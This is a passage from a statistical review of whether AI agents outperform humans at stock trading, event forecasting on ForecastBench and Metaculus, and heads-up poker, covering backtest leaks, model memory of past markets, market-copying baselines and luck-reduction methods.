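The comparison favors trend following because that was the best of five simple rules Wang tried. The other four earned between −6.5% and 4.9% in 2026, less than four of the six models did. An investor in January 2026 would not have known which rule to choose. The 67.4% in 2020 also depends on a list of stocks chosen with hindsight. The index fund is a better baseline because an investor could easily have picked it in advance.

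GPT-5.6 Luna traded the 2026 market 12 times, with returns from 1.5% to 16.1%. Two of those runs beat the index fund, and none of the other models' 19 runs did. A developer who published only the best run could have claimed that the agent beat the market by four percentage points.

### Returns without skill

In Wang's median run, exposure to the market and to common investment styles accounted for 78% of the return. The remaining return, or alpha, was not statistically significant in any of the 91 runs. The largest t-statistic was 1.79 in absolute value, below the roughly 2 needed for significance.

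The results contain fewer significant alphas than expected by chance. If 91 agents without skill had independent results, four or five would be expected to pass a 5% test, and the probability that none would pass is about 1%. The likely reason is that the runs are not independent, because they share three markets and the agents often behave similarly. Wang's standard errors may also be slightly too large. The study is therefore weaker evidence than 91 independent failures would be.

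The average alpha over all runs is more informative than any single run, and it was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. As a group, these models therefore probably had little or no positive alpha in these markets. An individual model could still have a modest edge, because a single year-long run can reliably detect only an alpha of about 20% or more.

Wang also compared the agents' individual trades with random stocks from the same sector on the same day. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile of these random picks, compared with an expected average of 50 for an agent with no skill. Even if all 91 runs were independent, the standard error would be about three percentile points, so a result of 54 could easily be luck.

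The agents may have been worse at selling than at buying. In the five trading days after a purchase, the bought stock beat the index fund by 0.18% on average (t-statistic 1.3). In the five trading days after a sale, the sold stock beat the fund by 0.32% on average (t-statistic 2.2). Part of both gains comes from choosing the stock list with hindsight. The difference is small, but a skilled trader's purchases should do better than the stocks it sells.

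Wang also found that all five models that traded regularly preferred to buy stocks with positive headlines, but the benchmark's news score had almost no relation to the following week's returns. The rank correlation between the two was 0.004, where 1 would mean that the score ranked the stocks exactly in order of their returns and 0 would mean no relation.

Two of the models also traded without headlines, and again with other companies' headlines. Without headlines, their returns were 0.3 percentage points lower on average (interval from 3.4 points lower to 2.7 points higher). With the wrong headlines, their returns were 2.2 points lower (from 5.3 points lower to 1.1 points higher). Wang concludes that the agents earned as much without their headlines, but the intervals are wide enough that correct headlines could still add several percentage points per period.

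### False profits from early news

A backtest can produce profits that no real trader could have earned. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the stock market closes, and its price jumps the next morning. If a researcher matches news to prices by date alone, the simulated agent can read the announcement and buy at the 16:00 price, which was set before the news came out.

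This error made Wang's headline rule appear to earn 0.32% per trade when it actually lost 0.067%. Trades on headlines published after the market closed earned 1.03% each in the faulty backtest and lost 0.083% in the corrected one.

The same mistake makes several kinds of news look useful. Wang sorted headlines into 22 categories by event, such as earnings or mergers, and by whether they were good or bad for the company. With matching by date, five categories had a significant relation to the next day's return, when chance would produce about one. With the correct timing, none did. Betting against a stock after bad earnings news appeared to beat the index by 0.79% with matching by date, but by 0.08% with the correct timing.

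To make the false profit, an agent must both see the news early and trade at the price from before the news. Wang let two models read the evening's headlines before deciding, but still carried out their orders at the next morning's opening price. Their returns were no better than those of agents that got the news on time, because the opening price already reflected the headlines.

Researchers can test for such leaks by changing the future data. Wang's software replays a model's recorded answers in a copy of the market where all prices and headlines after a certain day are random. If this changes anything the agent saw up to that day, information from the future has leaked into the test.

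To test the check, Wang planted 48 leaks in recorded runs. The check caught all of them when it changed the future data right after days on which the agent made decisions. When it used fixed points in each period instead, it missed 12 leaks in the 2026 runs because none of those points fell on a decision day.

### Models that remember the market

A model can still draw on what it learned in training even when its data is correctly timestamped. In Wang's memory test, GPT-5.6 Luna's answers about stock moves in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, even though it was given no data. For periods after its training ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, and the 95% interval included zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also showed strong recall of 2022, with a correlation of 0.52, while the small Llama model showed almost none.

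An agent whose model was trained on data from the test period could buy the stocks that rose in that data, and its backtest would show extraordinary apparent skill. *Profit Mirage* (2025), which Wang cites, found that some trading agents' backtested returns vanished once the test extended beyond the period covered by their models' training data.

In Wang's own benchmark, however, memory seems to have had little effect. Named runs earned 1.3 percentage points more on average than matching blind runs, but their beta was also 0.21 higher, so the agents mainly had more exposure to the market when they could see real names. Real names also did not make GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts more accurate. The model may not have connected the task with what it remembered, and a different prompt could have made that easier.

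Remembering the test period would normally make an agent look better than it is, so the lack of significant alpha in 2020 and 2022 is stronger evidence against skill than it would be if the models had known nothing about those years. A successful backtest is weaker evidence of skill unless researchers show that memory did not produce the success.

### Smaller losses in a falling market

The agents' one apparent success was in 2022, when four of the six models lost less than the index fund and the other two made a small profit. Any of them might have satisfied an investor who wanted protection from a falling market.

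Most of that protection came from holding cash. On an average day in 2022, the agents had 44% of their money in stocks. A portfolio with 44% split equally among the 56 stocks and the rest in cash would have lost about 5.5% before interest. The average blind run lost 4.0%, and interest on the cash would account for part of the difference.

The same caution reduced the agents' returns in 2020. According to Wang, the agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, but only 14% at its low in March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they were back to 42%. Their average for the whole year was 49%. Keeping that share constant, split equally among the 56 stocks, would have earned about 20%, compared with 8.9% for the average blind run. The agents' timing therefore cost them around 11 percentage points in 2020, while their decisions in 2022 gained at most one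 or two.

An agent's owner can control this caution with an instruction. In a separate test, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The instruction reduced the share it held in stocks by 30 percentage points and its portfolio's largest fall from a peak by 9.4 points. But an instruction to hold 30% in cash at all times reduced the largest fall by 12.7 points, so the protection did not require the model to judge when the market was risky.

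Two further experiments show how much the instructions matter. When Wang allowed agents to bet on falling prices, their returns were 9.0 percentage points higher in 2022 and 14.4 points lower in 2020. When Wang gave agents accounts that allowed borrowing, none borrowed, although the models in Alpha Arena had borrowed heavily. The agents followed risk rules fairly well, but no rule made them better at choosing stocks.

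### Results in favour of AI traders

Some AI portfolios have far outperformed their benchmarks. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tested several models on Chinese stocks from the start of 2024 to 10 April 2026, hiding the companies' identities to limit the effect of memory. Klement (2026) reports in *AI cannot pick stocks* that Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. Kimi lost 24.2% over the same period.

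The best of several models beat the index by 48 percentage points over more than two years, which is far more impressive than a lucky month, but the worst trailed it by 61 points. According to Wang, the study attributed most of the agents' returns to market and style exposure, which investors could have gotten by buying a similar group of stocks without an AI agent.

In another study, an AI portfolio returned 29.5% a year, with a statistically significant alpha of 9.65% after adjusting for the usual market and style exposures, including momentum. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) summarises the paper by Steven Edwards, who asked a language model to choose stocks in the role of 100 different investors. Edwards combined their choices into one portfolio, giving more weight to larger companies, and tested it only on data from after the model's training ended.

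Edwards nevertheless attributes the gain to large technology stocks, which rose sharply during the test because of enthusiasm about AI. An alpha can remain after the usual adjustments even if it comes from a group of stocks rising together, because those adjustments don't cover every such group. A matched random baseline, made of random portfolios of equally large technology companies, would help test this explanation. If those portfolios earned about as much as the model, it had chosen a good group of stocks but not the best companies within it.

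The 100 investors also added little variety. A portfolio from only 25 of them overlapped 88% with the full one, and a portfolio from a single request with no role overlapped 92%. The model seems to have repeatedly named the same famous companies, which would have hurt the portfolio in a year when those companies did badly.

JPMorgan's backtest has a stronger comparison than most. According to PYMNTS, its eight agents beat both the traditional portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds and the bank's own rule-based model for adjusting investments to market conditions. The second comparison is more useful because it tests whether the agents improve on a system that already reacts to the market. But the results come from simulations on past data, where the agents' memory of the period, information not yet available at the time, or the choice of agents could have helped. A live test with a fixed set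 of agents would be much better evidence.

### Stronger models and specialised systems

The negative results may not apply to every trading agent, because researchers have mostly tested general-purpose models with simple instructions. Wang's agents answered one prompt per decision, without tools, long-term memory or private data. A trading firm could give a stronger model its own research, faster news and software that controls the size of each trade. Wang agrees that an agent with its own advantage, such as private data, would be a different system, but notes that the benchmark could score it the same way.

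Nof1's founder, Azhang, similarly told ThinkAdvisor that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" and argued that they need sophisticated software and data around them. Azhang thinks the models are good at research but give the wrong weight to analyst ratings, insider trades and changes in sentiment. They also mistime trades, choose the wrong position sizes and trade too often. Nof1 has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because, according to Sina, it plans to offer a platform where users can build their own trading agents.

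A specialised system might have an advantage in speed. Wang studied ten heavily covered stocks in 2026 and found that their prices moved 0.40% in the direction of earnings and guidance news by about an hour after the headline. An agent that traded within seconds might capture some of that move. Wang also tested trades within minutes of a headline and found no significant profit, but the test included only 38 earnings and guidance events, so it could have missed a worthwhile profit. An AI agent would also have to compete with other firms' computers, which react within milliseconds.

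None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The most capable models in the live contests date from the first half of the year or earlier, and Wang's benchmark used small and mid-size ones. These results don't rule out that a stronger model would trade better, though better reasoning may not help much when prices already reflect most public information. Companies with profitable agents also have a reason to keep their results private, because rivals could copy their methods and remove the profit.

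Results from trading agents that ordinary users fund with real money may become another source of evidence. Wang reports that users already fund thousands of these agents, and cites Barton and colleagues' six-month record of two groups of them. Having many agents helps researchers see how agents behave and how much their results vary, but it does not make up for a short record, because all the agents trade in the same market at the same time.

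Nof1 plans to address some of these problems in Alpha Arena's second season, which had not begun by late November 2026. Sina reports that Nof1 intends to run longer tests and compare the agents with a buy-and-hold strategy and a simple momentum rule. Developers who have saved their agent's daily balance and trades can already calculate its alpha and compare its choices with random stocks from the same sector, without running the model again.

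## Do AI forecasters match the best human forecasters?

In live tests, the best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. These tests are better evidence of skill than the trading contests, because a forecasting contest can include hundreds of questions about mostly unrelated events. But they are too small to rule out a modest lead for either side.

Most of the evidence comes from two projects. ForecastBench compares new AI forecasts with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024 on different questions. Metaculus gives bots and professional forecasters the same questions at the same time.

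### How ForecastBench scores forecasters

ForecastBench has two types of question. A program writes the dataset questions from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices, economic data and records of armed conflict. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, argues in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that market questions are in some ways the better test. Dataset questions mostly require looking up numbers and working out base rates, which suits language models, while market questions often require judgment about one-off events.

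The AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market probability is 60%, a forecaster predicts 70%, and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did.

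ForecastBench then converts the average into a Brier Index, on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C))

Here A is the forecaster's average adjusted score and C is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and always answering 50% gets about 50. In August 2026, C was 0.0769 and the superforecasters' A was −0.0173, so their index was 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6.

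The overall score is the plain average of the market and dataset scores, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

### The parity claim of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The best system, from the developer Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

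Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

The claim of parity relies on one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the institute's table, which still had the superforecasters at the top. If Cassi were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would trail them by at least this much in about 41% of such tests. These p-values give no reason to think that the superforecasters are better, but only an equivalence test could support the claim that the AI forecasters match them, and the institute didn't report one.

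The institute's superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, and the institute warned that the statistical comparison becomes less reliable over time. It also said that the rankings could change as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI beating them.

A crowd's median forecast is usually more accurate than any one member's, so comparing one AI system with the median of 39 superforecasters may seem unfair to the AI. A commenter on *How well can large language models predict the future?* made this point about an earlier round. But Cassi's system gets some of the same benefit because it combines forecasts from several models.

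### Two-year-old human forecasts

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) criticised the comparison later that month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in them staying ahead of AI. The paper's main objection is that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It cites research in which teams consistently did better than individuals. Matching the 2024 scores is therefore a weaker achievement than matching a team of superforecasters who can discuss questions and revise their forecasts.

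The age of the forecasts matters less than the lack of teamwork, and it could favour either side. Humans may have improved since 2024, partly by using AI. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. But prediction markets may also have improved. If so, the market is harder for an AI system to beat in 2026 than it was for the superforecasters in 2024, and the adjusted score would understate the system's skill.

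Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions require much judgment. One of the institute's examples, whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depends on climate data just as a dataset question would.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have been published by early December. If the superforecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, the comparison will no longer depend on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment would prefer an ongoing contest with teams, regular updates and questions from decision-makers.

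Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a superforecaster who noted that ForecastBench tests many AI systems every two weeks, so eventually one will beat the human score by chance. In the same survey, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would overtake superforecasters on the benchmark in 2028, the median expert predicted 2030 and the median member of the public predicted 2033.

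### What copying the market would score

Forecasters on ForecastBench see a market price with each market question, so they could score well by repeating it. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post with public code, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market prices unchanged.

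The calculation involves two prices. The displayed price is the market price shown in the prompt, and ForecastBench records it ten days before forecasts are due. The due-date price is the market price on the deadline day, and ForecastBench uses it to measure difficulty. The due-date price is more accurate because it reflects ten more days of news. Its Brier score over 3,175 questions was 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the displayed price.

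Someone who submitted the due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. Submitting the displayed price instead would worsen the score by 0.0076 and lower the index to 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)), or 70.93. Dominus calls this the copier line.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | About 50 |
| The institute's own test models, without a price | 51.5 |
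| The same models, shown a price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the displayed price | 70.93 |
| Anyone who submits the due-date price | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without a market price, the institute's own models scored little better than a constant forecast of 50%. Being given the price raised their score by about 16 points, but submitting that price unchanged would have scored higher still. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below the baseline that copies the market price.

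It is fair for a model to use the market price, because the superforecasters saw one too. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." But a score of 70 on these questions is no evidence that a model can forecast. The relevant figure is the lead over the copier line, which was 4.67 points for the superforecasters and 5.67 for Cassi.

Dominus also found that many leading entries submitted forecasts very close to the market's. One anonymous system was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. This doesn't prove that the system copied the market, because a good forecaster would often agree with a good market.

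Index scores from different dates aren't comparable. In April 2026, superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. The newly resolved questions were harder, which raised C by 37% and lowered everyone's index. Comparing Cassi's August score of 76.6 with the superforecasters' April score would wrongly suggest that the humans were well ahead.

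### 527 comparisons with the market

Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries was significantly better or worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were worse and none was better.

Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that forecasters saw, but the test uses the adjusted score, which is relative to the due-date price. That price wasn't in the prompt and is harder to beat, so an entry that copied the displayed price exactly could be among the 442. The tests therefore show that most entries were less accurate than the market was on the due date, but not that nobody improved on the price in the prompt.

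Before the correction, only Cassi and the superforecasters were significantly better than the due-date price. Cassi's Brier score was better by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was better by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354, p = 0.017).

Dominus argues that these two results need no correction because other people had already singled out both forecasters. That argument is good for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi. The institute named Cassi in July because it was already leading, and many of the questions behind that lead were presumably also in the August data. Cassi's p-value should still be corrected for the number of systems it came out ahead of.

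Cassi's lead over the superforecasters, the first by an AI on market questions, is only 0.0047. The two forecasters' intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference, so the lead is less than half a standard error. By the 2.8 rule, the smallest gap this comparison could reliably detect is about 0.035, which is larger than either forecaster's lead over the market. Even an unlimited number of AI forecasts would lower that threshold only to about 0.024, because the superforecasters have only 57 resolved market questions.

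According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested whether an AI system could improve on the market's forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters did better than the market. In September 2025, for example, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's forecast was in the low 90s.

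One confident success is weak evidence, though. A forecaster who said 100% instead of 92% improved their Brier score by 0.0064 when the cut happened. Without the cut, their score would have been 0.154 worse, so it takes 24 such successes to make up for one failure. The US central bank normally sets rates only eight times a year, and the test went back only to November 2024.

### Metaculus's professionals against its bots

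Metaculus's contests avoid the biggest problems with ForecastBench's human scores. Ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots by their results on other questions in the same tournament.

The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question that resolves yes is:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

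If the answer is no, the formula uses the probabilities given to no. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. An average of −1.25 means they gave about 1% less.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
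| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 |

The figures up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score with a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The summer interval in the table uses that standard error.

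The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The change of nearly 19 points is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The further one-point change by the summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is less precise, so it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal. The spring data are enough to conclude that the bots were within 5 points of the professionals, and the summer data are not quite enough. If the true gap was the same in both seasons, combining them gives an average of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1, so either team could plausibly have a small lead.

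The professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the two teams' average accuracy was nearly the same.

The humans look stronger in individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. By summer, professionals held the top four places and six of the top ten. But the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so their individual scores reflected some teamwork. The bots worked separately and benefited from one another only when Metaculus combined their forecasts. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

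Adding more bots eventually stopped helping. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because the weak ones made the combined forecast worse.

### Why the bots improved

Better models are one likely reason. The leading simple bot of mid-2025 used OpenAI's o3. All of the top ten independent bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring 2026 survey had used GPT-5.2 or a later version. Metaculus also ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and all eight did better at the higher level. If effort made no difference, the chance of that would be about 1 in 256 for independent comparisons, but these weren't independent because they used the same questions.

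The software around the models seems to have improved too. Metaculus runs simple bots that search the news, answer one standard prompt five times, and combine the answers. One came first in early 2025 and another came second of 96 that spring. Their best finish fell to 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as other developers built systems that did more research and combined more forecasts. *AI Forecasting in 2026* estimates that good software of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

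These explanations are plausible but unproven. Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots in its spring survey, and none was significantly related to the score after a correction for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation, at 0.42.

The bots' scores rose on every type of question between mid-2025 and spring 2026, from −14.8 to −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, from −32.9 to −5.02 on multiple-choice questions, and from −23.2 to 3.47 on numerical questions. The positive score on numerical questions fits the idea that AI is strongest where there is a lot of data, but it comes from at most 27 questions.

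Part of the narrowing could also have come from the 2026 questions leaving less room for disagreement, rather than from better bots. The teams' scores did differ less from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 18 points compared with 42 in mid-2025. But the average gap fell by a much larger proportion, from about half of the mid-2025 standard deviation to 7% of the 2026 one. Less room for disagreement alone would probably have shrunk the gap and the standard deviation by similar proportions.

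### The Metaculus Cup

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to humans and AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's bot came third. By 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who reports those standings, works with Preseen but still compares the results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

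The Cup has only about 50 questions, so the order at the top depends heavily on luck. Repeated success is better evidence of skill. Astral Codex Ten notes that two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. If the places were random among about 54 regular participants, we'd expect about two repeats instead of four. One of Preseen's bots, Preseen-Chestnut, had fallen to 40th by then.

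The result depends heavily on which humans the AI is compared with. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's simple bots, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd in a spring Cup with 1,130 humans, which put it in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. Most of the people it beat in the full field had answered few questions.

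The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026), so it has no final result yet.

### Why tests on past questions are weaker

Some researchers were claiming that AI had matched top forecasters well before live results supported the claim. They tested their systems on questions whose answers were already known, while trying to keep those answers from the model. Such tests are fast and cheap, but they are open to errors that a live contest rules out.

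In the AIA Forecaster report, the system had a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters. The researchers found that 1.65% of its search results contained information from after the forecast date.

Even that small share could matter, because the lead was only 0.003. A leak that revealed the answer would improve the score on a typical question by about 0.11, so such leaks on fewer than 3% of the questions would be enough to produce the whole lead. An agent may read many pages for each question. If it read 20 and the leaks were scattered at random, about 28% of the questions would have at least one leaked page. But leaks probably cluster on a few questions, and many reveal only part of the answer, so the real effect could be much smaller.

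The researchers also ran a live test in August 2025, comparing the system with market prices on 64 prediction-market questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the system had a Brier score of 0.1002 and that the researchers said 64 questions were too few to tell it apart from the market. This test avoids the leaks, but it included no superforecasters, so it doesn't support the claim that the system is indistinguishable from them.

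A different problem arises when researchers correct only the AI's forecasts. In a 2024 test by Phan and colleagues on 177 Metaculus questions, the AI's raw Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. They then adjusted the AI's forecasts with Platt scaling, which passes every probability through a fitted curve. If a forecaster is usually too cautious, the curve might turn 80% into 89% and 20% into 11%. The scaling improved the AI's score to 0.0934, slightly better than the crowd's.

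The adjustment is a legitimate part of a forecasting system, as long as researchers fit it on other questions. But they didn't apply it to the crowd's forecasts, which might have improved too, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI had better information or judgment than the humans. The remaining lead of 0.0018 is also far too small to detect with 177 questions.

Danny Halawi, another forecasting researcher, informally tested the system on different questions and couldn't reproduce the original result. Leaks of later information may have contributed to the original score, because search engines sometimes misdate pages and publishers update old articles.

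Asking models to pretend they don't know an outcome isn't a solution. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers tried this.

Tests on past questions are still useful for developing a system. Mantic, a forecasting company, uses them to compare designs, and its bot has ranked highly in live contests. A developer can test ten versions on old questions in a day, then enter the best one in a live tournament, which provides the result to cite as evidence of skill.

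### Questions that the contests leave out

Most questions in these contests are about whether something will happen within a few weeks or months. People who make decisions often want answers to conditional questions instead, such as how a new law would affect crime. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but that they didn't yet have a good measurement.

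Scoring these forecasts is hard because only one version of history happens. The institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play it out many times to see what difference the decision makes.

Both humans and AI have also been bad at forecasting AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One miss could be bad luck, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which points to a shared bias. An AI may therefore match the best humans on such questions only because it shares their bias.

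### Can AI pull ahead of the best humans?

In July 2026, Alexander thought that the best humans and the best bots were too close to tell apart, but by November wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The evidence supports "equal" better than "beat". Alexander cites ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, but Cassi's lead on ForecastBench's market questions could easily be due to chance, and the Cup is too short to separate forecasters of similar skill. In the Metaculus results published 12 days after Alexander's article, the professionals were still ahead by a tiny, statistically insignificant margin.

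In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams. They think much of politics is random and good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict.

The results so far don't show whether AI will pull ahead of the best human forecasters or level off near them, because AI would be about equal to them for a while in either case. In July, the trend suggested that bots would be well ahead of the best humans within a year, but Alexander had found no decisive refutation of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction and treated it as a test case. A lead on dataset questions wouldn't refute that prediction, which is about geopolitics.

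A clear AI win over a strong human team on geopolitical questions would count against them. The organisers would first need to define "meaningfully", for example as a lead of more than 5 head-to-head points. AI would meet that definition if the whole 95% interval for its lead were above 5. If its true lead were 10 points, a contest would need about 100 questions to have an 80% chance of showing this with noise like that of spring 2026, or about 550 with noise like that of mid-2025.

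If AI instead stayed within 5 points of the human team for several years, while models kept improving at other tasks, Kapoor and Narayanan's view would look much stronger. Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer by mid-2027 and a decisive answer a year later.

The human team would have to work without seeing the AI's forecasts, because it could secure a draw by copying them. Kapoor and Narayanan allow their human teams only "simple automated tools". Many professionals already use language models for research, so organisers would need to decide which tools to permit.

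Researchers could test the claim about a limit sooner by averaging the human and AI forecasts on each question. If the average is much more accurate than the human team alone, the humans must have missed something predictable, so they weren't yet at the limit. If averaging barely helps, the humans may be close to the limit, or both teams may be relying on the same news and making the same errors.

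## Do AI agents beat humans at games that mix luck and skill?

Specialised poker programs have beaten top professionals since 2017. In tests published by mid-2026, general-purpose language models lost to such programs, and researchers have rarely tested the models against strong human players. Poker is the best game for checking whether AI agents beat humans because the odds of every card are known, so researchers can estimate how lucky each player was.

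Most research uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game. Each player gets two private cards, five shared cards follow in stages, and players can bet as much as they have at each stage. Both must place a small forced bet before they see their cards, and the larger of the two is called the big blind. Researchers usually measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands, the unit used below unless another is given. Strong professionals win about 5, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

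### How many hands a match needs

Suppose a player's result over 100 hands has a standard deviation of 100 big blinds. By the 2.8 rule, detecting an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands takes (2.8 × 100 / 5)² = 3,136 blocks of 100 hands, or about 314,000 hands.

Real poker is noisier than that. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a standard deviation of 26 chips per hand, with a big blind of two chips, when a program played a million hands against itself. That is 13 big blinds per hand, or 130 per 100 hands, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of hands. Detecting an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands therefore takes about 530,000 hands. A match of 80,000 hands, which took four professionals two weeks in 2015, can reliably detect only an edge of about 13.

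Some tests of language models are far too short to separate skill from luck. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), nine models played 100 hands each against Slumbot, a strong older poker program. Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, finished ahead of GPT-5 by about 2.3 big blinds per hand. The standard error of that gap is about 1.8, so it could easily be luck. The software also couldn't read 79 of Qwen's 258 answers, and checked or called on its behalf instead.

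### Playing the same cards from both sides

One way to reduce the effect of luck in poker is to deal every hand twice and swap the players' cards the second time. Suppose an agent gets two aces against its opponent's two kings and wins 40 big blinds. In the mirrored hand, the opponent gets the aces and wins 30. The agent is 10 ahead over the two hands, which measures its play much better than the 40 it won with the better cards.

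A human who replayed a deal from the other side would remember the cards, so organisers need two people, one for each side. Ali Eslami and Phil Laak did this in a 2007 match of limit hold'em (poker with fixed bet sizes) against Polaris, a set of programs from the University of Alberta. Eslami lost $2,275 and Laak won $2,670. Either result alone would have been misleading about Polaris, because together the two men won only $395 over 1,995 mirrored deals. The University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports no statistically significant difference between the teams.

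Mirrored deals don't remove all the luck. If one player folds early and the other doesn't, the later cards matter in only one of the two hands. Good players also bluff at random, and a bluff may run into a strong hand.

### Subtracting the luck from each hand

AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, removes more of the luck. It starts with estimates of how much a player can expect to win from each situation, and uses them to correct the result for every chance event:

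corrected result = chips won + sum of (average estimate before the event − estimate after it)

Suppose an agent and its opponent have each put 50 big blinds into the pot, with one card to come and no more betting. The agent wins with 80% of the remaining cards, so it should win 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30 big blinds on average. Now suppose the hand is poorly estimated to be worth +40 after a good card and −20 after a bad one. The average estimate before the card is dealt is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 20 = 28.

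| Last card | Probability | Chips won | Correction | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | +50 | 28 − 40 = −12 | +38 |
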